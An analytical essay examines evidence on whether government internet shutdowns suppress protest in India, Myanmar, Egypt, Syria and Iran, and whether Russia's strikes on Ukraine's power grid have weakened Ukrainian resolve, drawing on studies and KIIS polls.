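Officials order shutdowns where they see or expect trouble, so places with shutdowns would have more unrest than other places even if shutdowns had no effect on it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Bayesian Analysis of Collective Action and Internet Shutdowns in India* (2022) summarises work by Michael Collyer and Joss Wright that measured this tendency in India from 2016 to 2019. Shutdowns were more likely on days with more riots. The coefficient was 0.09, with a 95% credible interval of 0.04 to 0.15, so the link is unlikely to be chance. In Jammu and Kashmir, the coefficient for riots (0.15) was about twice that for protests (0.07). Since riots and shutdowns were counted on the same day, some of the link could come from shutdowns setting off riots.

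Politics also affects where shutdowns happen. Miner (2025) found in *Strategic disruptions* that Indian authorities mostly imposed them in areas where the ruling party had less support, after violence by the opposition and before the army stepped up its own violence. Physical repression followed a different pattern. An analysis described on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, found that between 2012 and 2020 shutdowns hit an average of 9.6 districts a month in states where the BJP, India's national ruling party since 2014, shared power, compared with 2.7 elsewhere. Timing may explain some of that gap, because the BJP governed more states in the later years, when shutdowns were more common everywhere.

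Comparing protest counts in places with and without shutdowns can badly mislead. Suppose officials shut down the internet only in districts that would otherwise have ten protests each tomorrow, and the shutdown prevents half of them. If the calmer districts that stayed online average two protests each, the districts with shutdowns will still have two and a half times as many, and a researcher comparing the two groups will conclude that shutdowns cause protest. To avoid this mistake, the researcher needs a shutdown that hit some places harder than others for reasons unrelated to how likely they were to have protests.

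### Myanmar's mobile shutdown of March 2021

In mid-March 2021, six weeks after their coup, Myanmar's generals cut off mobile data across the whole country rather than only in the most rebellious townships. Some townships had much more mobile internet to lose than others, and Fertig's *Technology of liberation or control?* used this difference to estimate the shutdown's effects.

Fertig, a doctoral candidate at the University of Michigan, modelled how radio signals travel over Myanmar's terrain and estimated how many people in each township had usable mobile internet. The study combined this map with records of protests and violence from ACLED, a conflict-monitoring group, and with more than 17 million Facebook posts. Economists call the method difference-in-differences. It compares the change in well-covered townships with the change in poorly covered ones, so anything that affected both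 equally drops out. These invented numbers show the arithmetic:

| Townships | Protests before | Protests after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good mobile coverage | 20 | 10 | −50% |
| Poor mobile coverage | 20 | 16 | −20% |

The method attributes only the extra fall of 30 percentage points to the shutdown.

In the real data, daily Facebook posts fell by more than half and protests by about 25%. These before-and-after figures include the effects of everything else that happened that month. The difference-in-differences estimate is that for every additional 10,000 people with internet access, a township's protests fell by a further 8–9% and its Facebook posts by a further 2–3%. Fertig found no corresponding effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians. However, this method would not have detected a rise in killings that was equal in every township, so the overall level of violence may still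 have changed.

The main weakness is the assumption that well-covered and poorly covered townships would have changed in the same way without the shutdown. On 14 March, just before the shutdown, soldiers and police killed dozens of people in Hlaingthaya, an industrial suburb of Yangon, and the generals then put parts of the city under martial law. Yangon is also one of the best-connected places in Myanmar, so some protesters there may have stayed home because of the soldiers rather than the shutdown. If the crackdown explained the result, attacks on civilians would probably have risen more in well-covered townships, and they didn't. That is only somewhat reassuring, because martial law can also keep people off the streets without any attacks.

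The army kept imposing shutdowns, and Facebook activity kept falling most where coverage was best, but the effect on protest was no longer statistically significant. Fertig attributes this to the internet having become less useful to protesters. The army was arresting people for political posts, its supporters were flooding Facebook with threats, and users were censoring themselves, so a shutdown took away less. There may also have been too few street protests left to detect an effect, since many of the army's opponents had by then taken up arms.

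The same research, reported in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Technology of Liberation or Control?*, also found that over the long run, areas with better internet access had more political violence and more military control. This finding is harder to interpret because coverage is best in towns and along main roads, which an army would try to hold even if they had no coverage.

### More protests in India, but perhaps smaller ones

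The studies of India mostly point the other way. Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) used daily data on thousands of protests in India's 36 states and union territories in 2016. During a shutdown, each successive day of protest brought more violence than it typically did where people were still online. The effects on peaceful protest were weak and inconsistent. Rydzak argues that people turn to violence when they can't communicate because a riot takes little planning, while a peaceful march requires them to agree on a time, a route and some rules.

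That is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that officials shut down the internet where violence was about to get worse. Rydzak also used only a single year of data, and one crisis in Kashmir could account for much of the result. In July 2016 Indian forces killed Burhan Wani, a popular militant commander there, which set off months of stone-throwing and police shooting while much of the valley had no mobile internet.

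Collyer and Wright got a different result from four years of data. Across India, the number of riots fell by 0.08 with each further day of a shutdown, while the number of protests did not change meaningfully. In Jammu and Kashmir, neither changed. This is weak evidence that shutdowns calm riots, because most riots die down within days anyway. A more useful study would compare riots during shutdowns with equally serious riots in places that stayed online.

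Belenkov and Sedashov (2025), in *A cork or a faucet?*, used district-level data from 2016 to 2022 to test whether a shutdown on one day predicted the number of protests in the same district the next day. Because the protests they counted came after the shutdown, they could not have prompted it, but officials' expectation of them could have. An official who hears on Monday about a march planned for Tuesday might cut the internet on Monday.

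Belenkov and Sedashov found that shutdowns led to more protests. They call the evidence compelling in their English abstract, but in the Russian one they write only that the models that reached statistical significance showed an increase. They had no attendance data, so they warn that a shutdown may produce more protests with fewer people in total.

That warning could reconcile much of the conflicting evidence. If ten neighbourhood gatherings of 1,000 people replace one rally of 50,000, the number of protests rises tenfold but turnout falls by 80%. A researcher counting events would conclude that the shutdown backfired, while a minister watching the main square would think it had worked.

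### When a crowd splits up

Ten small crowds may be easier or harder to handle than one large one, depending on how many police are available, and Egypt didn't have enough. In the early hours of 28 January 2011, after three days of unrest, President Hosni Mubarak's government shut down the internet and mobile networks. Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, describes how protests that had centred on Tahrir Square then broke out all over Cairo and overwhelmed the police by 6 pm. The government called in the army, which stayed practically neutral, and Mubarak fell on 11 February.

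Hassanpour explains this with a model in which each person joins a protest once enough of their contacts have joined. For example, a student might join if at least half of her contacts do. Online she follows ten people, and only two are marching, so she stays at home. Without the internet she knows only what three neighbours are doing, and if two of them are marching, she joins. Here the shutdown hid eight people who were staying at home, but it could just as easily have hidden eight who were marching, so the model explains how a shutdown can spread protest without predicting that it will.

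Egypt is also a single case, and Cairo might have seen large, scattered protests on 28 January even without the shutdown. It was a Friday, and activists had already called for mass protests after midday prayers. People could gather at hundreds of mosques without arranging anything online.

*Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020) tracked daily protests in African countries before, during and after shutdowns between 2017 and mid-2019. The results varied, but protest often continued at the same level or grew. In Sudan, people kept demonstrating through a social media block that lasted from December 2018 to February 2019, and the army removed President Omar al-Bashir that April. Rydzak has suggested that shutdowns may have hastened the fall of al-Bashir and of Algeria's Abdelaziz Bouteflika. But a government that is close to falling has more reason to try a shutdown,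 so the order of events is weak evidence that the shutdowns contributed.

*A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (Ruohonen, 2021) examined 125 countries between 2000 and 2019 and found the opposite, that shutdowns and government monitoring of social media tend to go with fewer protests. However, countries that do both often ban opposition parties and jail activists too, which would also reduce protests.

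Fertig's study deserves the most weight because it is the only one in which officials did not tailor the shutdown to local unrest. It suggests that a government can reduce peaceful protest by suddenly cutting off mobile data, at least early in a crisis and where people organise on one platform. None of the studies gives good evidence that shutdowns reduce violence.

### Two days offline in Uttar Pradesh

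Shutdowns also harm people who never protest, but in India many of them don't seem to turn against the government that ordered the shutdown. A survey by Lokniti, an Indian polling programme, found that 56% of people supported shutdowns. In *Personal Experience and Public Support for Internet Shutdowns in Rural India*, Garimella, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Collis tested whether personal experience of shutdowns would reduce that support. They expected it to, because earlier research had found that people who lose electricity or water under a policy like the policy less.

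In August 2024, Garimella and colleagues paid 246 villagers in the state of Uttar Pradesh 1,000 rupees each, about $12, to give up the internet on their phones for 48 hours. Surveyors capped each phone at 10 megabytes of data and checked screenshots to confirm compliance. Support for government shutdowns rose from 83.7% (206 people) before the experiment to 87.4% (215 people) afterwards, which the researchers do not regard as a significant shift.

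Many participants said they spent the time with their families or caught up on work. About 27% found the two days uncomfortable, but support rose slightly even among people who reported a bad experience. One man said that if the government banned the internet, it must be for people's benefit. Support for shutdowns to prevent communal riots rose by 4.3 percentage points, but support for shutdowns during elections fell by 4.6 points and for those against exam cheating by 2.9.

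The study had no control group, so people may have changed their answers simply because someone asked them twice. The sample was 93% men, and only about one in ten of the people approached agreed to take part. Garimella and colleagues report that support rose by 12 points among BJP supporters and by only 1 point among everyone else. But the percentages behind that split fit groups of 58 and 188 people, which seems inconsistent with their statement that 65% of the sample supported the BJP, so the split is weak evidence.

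More seriously, the experiment left out the people a shutdown hurts most. For ethical reasons, the surveyors excluded anyone who needed the internet for work during those two days. Human Rights Watch's *No Internet Means No Work, No Pay, No Food* quotes a mother of five in Rajasthan who, during shutdowns, had no work or pay and could neither withdraw money nor collect her food rations. Participants in the experiment, by contrast, took a paid break that ended on a known date, while their neighbours stayed online. Still, the experiment suggests that a short shutdown loses an Indian government little support among people who can manage without the internet, which helps explain why officials order so many.

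### Shutdowns and killing in Syria

Syrian government forces killed significantly more people during nationwide internet outages, the opposite of what we would expect if shutdowns replaced force. The increase was strongest in regions where they were fighting the opposition directly. *Pulling the plug* (Gohdes, 2015) found this by comparing the outages with daily records of killings by government forces. The data ran from March 2011 to September 2013, according to Myers West's *Syria* (2015).

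Gohdes considered two explanations in an article for the political science site Good Authority. The government might have cut the internet to stop rebels from coordinating while the army attacked them, or to hide massacres. To test the second explanation, Gohdes estimated how many deaths had gone unrecorded on days with and without the internet. The estimates showed no systematic difference, so either the government wasn't trying to hide massacres or it didn't succeed. The Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone* adds that fighting also rose significantly on the day before an outage, which fits the idea that shutdowns were part of planned offensives.

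So the Syrian government wasn't using shutdowns to avoid fighting. The outages didn't necessarily cause the killing, since a planned offensive would produce both.

Gohdes's later research found that shutdowns can hamper security services as well as protesters. According to the Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence*, the Syrian government's violence was more targeted where it allowed more internet access and more indiscriminate where it restricted access. A likely reason is that security services use the internet to find people, and can read a suspect's messages and trace his friends only while he is online.

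### Kashmir and Manipur

In the ten days or so before India cut off Kashmir's phones in August 2019, the central government flew in tens of thousands of extra paramilitary police, around 38,000 according to press reports. Hundreds of thousands of soldiers and police were already stationed in the region. Security forces strung razor wire across the streets of Srinagar, the largest city, and enforced a curfew. Police detained three former chief ministers of the state. In November the home ministry told parliament that the authorities had detained 5,161 people since 4 August and were still holding 609.

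Even so, thousands of people marched in the Srinagar neighbourhood of Soura after Friday prayers on 9 August. They lived close together and could meet at a mosque, so they didn't need phones. Residents then dug trenches and built barricades to keep the police out.

Indian officials argued that the shutdown saved lives. They had some evidence, because far fewer people died in the weeks after August 2019 than in the summer of 2016, when more than 80 people were killed after Wani's death. But the authorities had cut off mobile internet in 2016 too. The 2019 shutdown was more complete because it included landlines, but the government also brought in reinforcements and arrested likely leaders in advance. We can't tell from the comparison which of these measures kept the death toll down.

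In Manipur in 2023, the shutdown and the troops together did not stop the violence. Miner (2023), in *The Worrying Trend of Internet Shutdowns in India*, reports that the government imposed a curfew and deployed 10,000 troops with orders to shoot on sight. By mid-September, police had counted 175 deaths, most from the first weeks. Officials had reason to worry about rumours. Indian newspapers reported that a false story about a murdered Meitei woman, illustrated with a photograph from an unrelated case in Delhi, had helped to provoke attacks on Kuki women. But the shutdown also delayed news of a real attack. On 4 May a mob filmed its assault on two Kuki women. The video did not become public until 19 July, and police announced the first arrest the next day.

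### Iran: more force with each tighter shutdown

In Iran, the worst of the killing in January 2026 took place on the nights of 8 and 9 January, just as the nationwide blackout began. Amnesty International described security forces firing rifles and shotguns from streets and rooftops. Iran has not said how many people it deployed. The forces available included the police, the Revolutionary Guards, which outside estimates usually put at roughly 190,000 personnel, and the Basij, a volunteer militia that the Guards control.

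Estimates of the death toll differ about tenfold. The government announced 3,117 deaths. Rosson and Anthonio cite 7,002 confirmed killings by 12 February and more than 11,730 further cases under investigation, which would bring the total to over 18,700 if all were confirmed. *Time* magazine quoted two health ministry officials who said as many as 30,000 people might have died in the two days alone. The range is so wide partly because the blackout kept families and hospitals from reporting deaths as they happened.

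Iran's earlier shutdowns may not help separate the effect of the blackout from that of the shooting, because many people were killed during those protests too. Amnesty International counted more than 300 deaths in November 2019, and Reuters reported about 1,500. United Nations investigators put the toll of the protests that began in September 2022 at about 550.

| Protests | Shutdown | People killed | Length of large protests |
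|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Nearly total, about six days | 300–1,500 | About a week |
| From September 2022 | Mobile curfews at night, about two weeks | About 550 | About three months |
| From December 2025 | Nationwide from 8 January | 3,117–30,000 | About two weeks |

The protests ended quickly in 2019 and 2026, when the shutdowns were nearly total. Security forces also killed people fastest in those years, with hundreds or more dead within a week in 2019 and thousands within days in 2026, compared with 550 over several months in 2022. With only three cases, and with shutdowns and killing becoming more severe together, nobody can say how much each contributed to ending the protests. Fear of being shot seems enough by itself to explain why people stopped protesting.

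The government also needed people on the ground to maintain the blackout. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) reports that the authorities jammed satellite signals with military equipment and searched for Starlink dishes on homes in Tehran. Searching a city of around nine million people roof by roof takes a police force, many more people than the few trained crews needed for jamming.

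### Myanmar: shutdowns without control

Myanmar's army combined its first long internet shutdown with mass shootings. The Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, a Burmese rights group, had counted fewer than 200 deaths when the army cut off mobile data in mid-March 2021, and more than 500 by the end of the month. Street protests shrank, but thousands of young people left the cities to train with ethnic armed groups or formed their own militias.

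Several years of local shutdowns did not stop those groups from organising. A study for the BBC found that by late 2024 the army fully controlled only 21% of Myanmar's territory, while ethnic armies and resistance groups held 42% and the rest was contested. Rebels had captured two of the army's regional headquarters, at Lashio in August 2024 and at Ann that December. The army was also probably smaller than most outsiders had assumed. A 2023 estimate published by the United States Institute of Peace put it at about 150,000 people, including 70,000 combat soldiers.

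The army won back some ground in 2025. China pressed one rebel group to hand back Lashio in April, and the army retook the towns of Kyaukme and Hsipaw in October. It relied on air strikes, drones and large numbers of conscripts, whom it had begun drafting in 2024. Shutdowns may have helped individual attacks by leaving residents and rebels without warning. But they don't explain the army's recovery well, because it had also imposed them throughout the years when it was losing.

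War is now the most common setting for shutdowns worldwide. Rosson and Anthonio attribute 40% of the shutdowns they counted in 2025 to conflict, or 125 shutdowns in 14 countries.

### What a shutdown might do alone

None of these governments tried to stop a mass movement with a shutdown alone. Egypt's government came closest, by accident, when its police gave way on the evening of 28 January. The crowds remained in the streets even though the internet was off for several more days. This is only one case, but it suggests that cutting off people's communications won't make them leave once they have gathered.

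A shutdown is more likely to work before people gather. Fertig's results suggest that it can prevent some peaceful protests if the organisers depend on the internet and have not prepared for losing it. This is incapacitation, and it mainly gives the government time. In Kashmir the government used that time to arrest politicians and put police on every corner. If it had left the streets unguarded, people could have arranged to meet through mosques, markets and relatives, as they did in Soura.

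These governments also wanted people to go back to work, which a shutdown could not make them do. After August 2019 many Kashmiri shopkeepers kept their shops closed for weeks in protest, although the government wanted to show that life was normal. In October it resorted to full-page newspaper advertisements urging people to reopen. Myanmar's generals needed striking railway workers, teachers and doctors to return to their jobs. Unlike the shutdown, their other penalties targeted the strikers. They sacked and arrested them, and in Yangon they evicted railway workers from state housing.

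Accidental outages would provide a cleaner test of what a shutdown does without soldiers. When a ship's anchor cuts an undersea cable, the timing doesn't depend on planned protests, and no troops arrive with the outage. If protests fell after such accidents by about the 25% seen in Myanmar, that would be good evidence that losing the internet is enough to keep some people from gathering.

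## Russia's strikes on Ukraine's power grid

Since October 2022, Russia has tried to break Ukraine's power grid with missiles and drones, because it can't order Ukrainian engineers to switch the grid off the way a government can order operators to switch off its own country's internet. Hackers from Russian military intelligence caused short blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but the missiles have done far more damage.

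Russia also has a demand that Ukraine could meet. It wants all of Donbas (Donetsk and Luhansk provinces in eastern Ukraine), including the cities that Ukrainian troops still hold. If the strikes work as compellence, Ukrainians or their government should become more willing to give up the region.

### From a missile to a cold flat

Nuclear plants supply most of the electricity that Ukraine still produces. The nine reactors under its control can together produce 7.7 gigawatts (GW) at full power, according to DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank. Reactors run best at a steady output, so coal, gas and hydroelectric plants supply the extra power needed when demand is highest.

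Large power plants send out electricity at very high voltage so that less of it is lost on the way. Transformers at substations then lower the voltage in steps until it is safe for homes. If a missile destroys the transformers that serve a plant, even an undamaged plant may have nowhere to send its power. *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead* describes how Russia spared the reactors at Ukraine's nuclear plants in the winter of 2025–26 but destroyed the equipment that connected them to consumers. This is also dangerous, because a reactor needs outside electricity for cooling even when it is shut down. In early December 2025, strikes on power lines left the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia occupies, without any outside supply. This was the eleventh such outage since the invasion, according to OSW (2025), a state-funded research centre in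 Warsaw.

The supply of power on a grid has to match demand at every moment. When supply falls short, the operator cuts off groups of customers in turn, on an hourly schedule, and keeps hospitals and other essential sites running. If too much supply disappears at once, automatic equipment disconnects whole districts before the operator can schedule cuts. A household can therefore lose power because a missile hit the nearest substation, or because a strike on a plant 300 kilometres away led to scheduled cuts.

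Heat and water often fail with the electricity because they depend on electric pumps. Many Ukrainian flats are heated by combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and pipe hot water to buildings, so a strike on one of these plants cuts off both. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) describes an elderly woman in Kyiv whose heat, gas and water stop when the power goes out. In November she had electricity for only a few hours a day. In a hard frost, standing water in radiators can freeze and burst the pipes, leaving the building cold after the power returns.

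### Changing targets, 2022–2025

On 10 October 2022 Russia fired cruise and ballistic missiles at cities across Ukraine. Over that first winter it concentrated on the transmission network, especially high-voltage substations (Global Rift, *The War on the Grid*, 2026). It attacked many regions at once, which forced Ukraine to spread out its air defences. The International Criminal Court later issued arrest warrants over these strikes for four senior Russians, including Sergei Shoigu, who was defence minister during the campaign.

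In the spring of 2024 Russia shifted its attacks to power plants. United Nations monitors recorded nine waves of attacks between 22 March and 31 August, and reported that Russia had destroyed about 9 GW of generating capacity, half of what Ukraine needs in winter. By June, 73% of the country's thermal generating units were out of operation. Some cities went without power for 12 hours or more a day, even in summer. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, lost 90% of its generating capacity, according to The Kyiv Independent.

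Ukraine recovered much of this capacity faster than the damage might suggest. In September 2025 the energy minister said the country would have 17.6 GW available for the coming winter, which OSW describes as close to the level at the start of 2024. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet in exile, put available capacity at just over a third of the pre-war total. Ukraine could manage with so little partly because millions of people had left and many factories had closed.

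### One city at a time

In the winter of 2025–26 Russia switched from dispersed attacks to striking one city at a time, with more missiles and drones than the local air defences could stop. This caused the power systems of Dnipro, Zaporizhzhia, Kharkiv and Kyiv to collapse.

The Odessa Journal reported that Ukraine's security service counted 256 air attacks on power and heating sites in the first months of that heating season. Of these, 151 (59%) were on substations, 49 on thermal power plants, 45 on combined heat and power plants and 11 on hydroelectric plants. Washington Examiner's *How Russia is successfully freezing Ukraine* also describes a shift in Russia's attacks from power plants to the substations and lines that carry their electricity.

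Temperatures fell to −21°C, and millions of people spent long periods without heating, electricity or water. A United Nations commission of inquiry heard from 255 people who lived through it, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026). One man in Kyiv forced himself to stay awake because he was afraid of freezing to death in his sleep. Older people stayed in their unheated flats during air raids because they might get trapped in a lift if the power failed.

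Ukraine as a whole continued to function. OSW's *Racing against the next winter* (April 2026) concluded that Russia had significantly weakened the power system but again failed to paralyse it. Petrol and diesel deliveries continued, and Ukraine ended the winter with more gas in storage than in previous years of the war.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Russia resumed mass attacks on the grid at the end of the summer. On the night of 13 October it significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky. The national grid operator, Ukrenergo, brought back rolling blackouts. Two days later its chief executive, Vitalii Zaichenko, advised businesses and households to get their own sources of power.

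On 3 November, Russia launched a still larger attack, with 289 drones, 59 cruise missiles and 17 ballistic missiles, which stopped generation at three DTEK power plants. Culverwell (2026), in *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*, adds that three of the drones flew at a substation that the Khmelnytskyi nuclear plant needs to run stably. Many residents had already started leaving Kyiv ahead of the winter. On 8 November, RFE/RL's *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity* reported that 600,000 people were without power in the Dnipropetrovsk region alone.

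By 21 November the energy ministry had counted more than 1,000 strikes since September. In early December most regions had hourly outage schedules, and industrial users had limits on their power use, according to h.ua's *Атаки на енергетику* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary.

### How fast Ukraine can repair the damage

In early January 2026, Green Deal Ukraina (2026), an energy research project, estimated that a month of repairs had restored about 1.4 GW, after subtracting new losses. At that pace, replacing the 9 GW lost in 2024 would take more than six months. It would probably take longer, because crews make the easiest repairs first. In Ukrinform's *Expert on Ukraine’s power system after Russian strikes*, an energy expert said that a new transformer from Austria or Germany can take up to four months to arrive. He did not expect two of Kyiv's main heat and power plants to recover fully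 before the next heating season.

Nobody outside the Ukrainian government can reliably total the losses. Ukraine stopped publishing detailed data on its power system in October 2022 because the data would help Russia choose targets. A plant may also appear in the count more than once if Russia damages it again after repairs.

Repeated strikes are now a large part of the problem. They damage equipment before crews have finished the previous repair (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter*). Ukraine's energy minister has accused Russia of targeting the repair crews (Vivdych, 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*). An attack on Kyiv on 2 December killed three energy workers.

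Ukraine has adapted by stocking spare parts, sending out mobile repair crews and building large batteries that can replace lost power for a few hours. More towns and businesses now have their own small generators, which are harder to knock out together than one big plant. Ukraine also buys electricity from its European neighbours, with an agreed limit of about 2.1 GW for that winter. In November 2025 it imported 414,700 megawatt-hours, an average of a little under 0.6 GW. These imports replaced only a small part of what the strikes had destroyed.

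### What Ukrainians told pollsters

In a telephone survey of 1,003 people between 23 and 29 January 2026, during the worst winter of the war, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) found that 65% were ready to endure the war for as long as necessary. Re: Russia's *Between The Inevitable and The Unreliable* puts the share at 57% in the first half of 2025 and 60% in the second, so it had risen slightly but was still lower than in 2022–2024. Only 5% of adults both said they weren't willing to hold out that long and gave power or heating as a reason, according to KIIS figures reported in *Ready for further resistance* by ArmyInform, the Ukrainian defence ministry's news agency.

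In January, 72% of Kyiv's residents said they would endure for as long as necessary, the highest share of any region. If cold and darkness made people give in, Kyiv should have been among the first places where that happened. But Kyiv differs from the rest of the country in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the strikes made people there more determined.

In October, KIIS asked more directly what Ukraine should do if Russia tried to leave people without electricity, heat and sewage that winter. Grushetskyi (2026), in *Russian strikes on Ukraine, Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries*, reports that 76% wanted to continue armed resistance, almost the same share as in August and September. In the east, the share who would comply with Russia's demands rose from 15% to 24%, but this could be chance because each region had so few respondents.

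In the next survey, conducted between 21 November and 2 December, the share of Ukrainians willing to endure for as long as necessary fell to 55%, according to Grushetskyi (2026), in *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*. The fall of about 8 points from October is larger than sampling error would normally produce. Few of the people who changed their minds became willing to surrender. The clearest change was a rise in the share who couldn't answer, from 11–13% to 18%.

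| KIIS surveys | Would endure as long as necessary | Reject giving up all of Donbas | Would accept it for security guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 65% | 52–54% | 39–40% |
| October 2026 | 62–63% | 61% | 35% |
| 21 November–2 December 2026 | 55% | 61% | 33% |

The last two columns matter most here because they concern what Russia is demanding. Fewer people were prepared to endure a long war in December than in January, but fewer were also prepared to give up Donbas. So far, the strikes may have made people somewhat wearier of the war without making them more willing to accept Russia's demands.

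### Would giving in end the attacks?

KIIS also ran an experiment that helps explain why. It randomly split respondents into three groups and described to each a different deal in which Ukraine would give up Donbas. Only 19% would accept a deal that required Ukraine to withdraw first and offered limited American guarantees afterwards, while 42% would accept one that sent Western troops to Ukraine first, with a duty to repel any new attack. The basic version left out these details, and 33% would accept it.

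In the condition for complying set out at the start, s is the chance of suffering even after giving in. The experiment changed s but kept the demand for territory the same, and acceptance more than doubled between the worst terms and the best. Each group had only 320 to 355 people, but a gap of 23 points is much too large to be due to chance.

Many Ukrainians think s is high. In the January surveys, 57% were convinced that Russia would attack again after a freeze in the fighting, even if Ukraine had guarantees, and another 26% put the chances at about even. If we count the first group as 100%, the second as 50% and everyone else as zero, the average perceived chance is still 70%. Nearly 70% thought Russia was trying either to exterminate Ukrainians or to destroy their state and nation. Someone who believes that has little reason to expect that giving up Donbas would keep the heating on. Russia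 could make the winter worse without changing this calculation much.

### Whom the polls miss

KIIS calls mobile phones in territory that the Ukrainian government controls. It can't reach people under Russian occupation, and it doesn't interview those who left the country after February 2022. Many who doubted that Ukraine could resist may be in these groups. The strikes could add to this bias, because a family that leaves a cold flat for Poland is no longer surveyed. People whose phones are dead or whose local mast has no power are also harder to reach, although KIIS's fieldwork lasts long enough to reach many of them between outages.

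People who do answer surveys may give the reply that sounds patriotic. KIIS has tested for this by asking people about a random acquaintance instead of themselves. On the Donbas question, this gave the same result as asking directly. A similar test put trust in Zelensky at 53%, against 61–62% when people answered for themselves. So patriotic answers might inflate some of these figures by 8 or 9 points, but they probably don't hide a majority for surrender.

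A better argument that the strikes work is that fatigue builds slowly, though the decline in people's willingness to endure in spring 2026 was not permanent. In April, after the cold had passed, only 46–49% of people in the west, centre, south and lower Dnipro regions were willing to endure for as long as necessary. Perhaps people held together during the emergency and felt the strain afterwards. By September, the figures in those regions had risen to between 55% and 66%.

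The latest decline in willingness to endure the war could turn out differently. In Kyiv, the share prepared to endure fell from 76% in late October to 63%, and the share who couldn't answer rose from 7% to 22%, according to h.ua's *Готовність терпіти війну знизилася до 55%* (2026). If about a tenth of respondents lived in Kyiv, roughly its share of the population, the first change is within the margin of error and the second is just outside it. Outages are only one possible cause. KIIS also mentions the terror attacks on civilians, international events and domestic politics, and belief in the American-mediated peace talks had dropped to 16%. A poll from February or March 2027 would be much better evidence on whether a second harsh winter reduces willingness to endure when the first did not.

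### Pressure on the government

A government can give in even if its population stays defiant. The strikes could also have turned Ukrainians against Zelensky, and some were angry with the authorities. In a December 2025 KIIS poll, 31% mainly blamed the Ukrainian authorities for the outages for not preparing, while 54% mainly blamed the Russian strikes. Yet trust in Zelensky stayed at 61–62% through January.

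Ukraine's position on territory has softened since the early years of the war, when it aimed to recover all its occupied land. By May 2026, Chatham House (2026) judged that the country could accept a truce that froze the current front line. The strikes may have contributed to this change, but Ukraine had already accepted an American proposal for a full 30-day ceasefire in March 2025, before the worst winter, and had strong battlefield reasons to do so. The government had not given in to the remaining demand, for the rest of Donbas, by early December 2026.

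The strikes have had more influence on the smaller question of whether the two countries should stop attacking each other's energy supplies. Each side was trying to use its own attacks to end the other's. Ukraine has been bombing Russian oil refineries, and Zelensky said in November that it had disabled more than half of Russia's refining capacity. On 9 December 2025 he offered to stop the bombing if Russia stopped hitting the Ukrainian grid, and the Kremlin refused, The Odessa Journal reported.

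### Energy truces

The United States brokered the first attempt at an energy truce in March 2025, but it was hard to enforce because nobody monitored it properly. Russia kept launching hundreds of drones a night, according to RBC-Ukraine, although most were reportedly aimed at military sites, railways and arms factories.

Russia agreed to another pause of about a week in late January 2026. PRIO's *‘Energy truce’ could be preamble to Ukraine peace deal* notes that this was hardly a change, since Russia usually left five or six days between its largest attacks. During the pause, Stezhensky (2026), in *ISW warns Russia’s energy truce could allow missile stockpiling*, reported a warning from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that Russia could use the time to stockpile missiles. Russian forces kept striking transport and other infrastructure, and on 2–3 February they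 launched a massive attack. The institute concluded that Russia had used the pause to stockpile missiles, RBC-Ukraine reported.

A major blackout hit Ukraine during that pause because the grid was too badly damaged to stay stable. Russia could not restore power just by halting its strikes.

Events in October 2026 gave Ukrainians little reason to trust the next truce. On 11 October President Donald Trump declared that both countries would observe an "energy ceasefire", although neither had confirmed it. Cook (2026) reports in *Russia and Ukraine keep ignoring Donald Trump* that Trump wanted the refinery strikes to stop because fuel prices were high before the American midterm elections. Fornusek (2026) reports in *'We have one refinery'* that Zelensky replied the next day that Ukraine would stop only if Russia stopped attacking Ukraine's power grid. A truce covering only refineries would have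 protected many Russian sites and one badly damaged Ukrainian one. Russia carried out its mass attack on 26 Ukrainian energy sites on 13 October, and Ukraine resumed its refinery strikes on 15 October.

When KIIS asked Ukrainians what to do if the United States threatened to cut support unless the refinery strikes stopped, and Russia promised nothing in return, 80% wanted the strikes to continue. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators were due to meet again in Abu Dhabi on 10 November, but neither side had signalled any movement on territory.

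Atalan (2026), in *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?*, argues that a lasting truce would need a short list of protected sites, independent satellite monitoring and graduated responses to violations. These would help with trust, because each side could see early whether the other was complying. But Russia may still value the strikes more than an end to the attacks on its refineries, and its refusals so far are consistent with that.

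### Morale and the war industry

The strikes could also work as a denial strategy, by depriving Ukraine's arms factories and railways of power. Some of the damage must do this. Factories have faced limits on electricity, and those that switch to diesel generators pay more for power. Oleksandr Danylyuk, a fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, told ABC News that Russia's objective was "cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization".

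It is very hard to tell from outside how much military production Ukraine has lost, because it keeps its arms factories' output and the details of its grid secret. It can also partly protect those factories by cutting power to homes first, which would make civilian suffering a poor measure of military damage. Much of its army's equipment comes from abroad in any case.

A denial strategy would leave Ukraine's army short of something it needs, but there is no clear public sign that power cuts have caused such a shortage. The UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russia was carrying out a state policy to deprive civilians of essential services and make them suffer, which is a punishment strategy. That legal finding concerns Russia's intentions and doesn't rule out military effects.

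### An army at the same time

Vladimir Putin said in September 2025 that Russia had more than 700,000 troops at the front. These troops are trying to take the same land that Russia demands in negotiations, and ACLED says the battle for the cities of Sloviansk and Kramatorsk could decide whether Ukraine gives in. If Ukraine eventually cedes Donbas, the power cuts will be only one of several explanations, which also include the fighting and American pressure.

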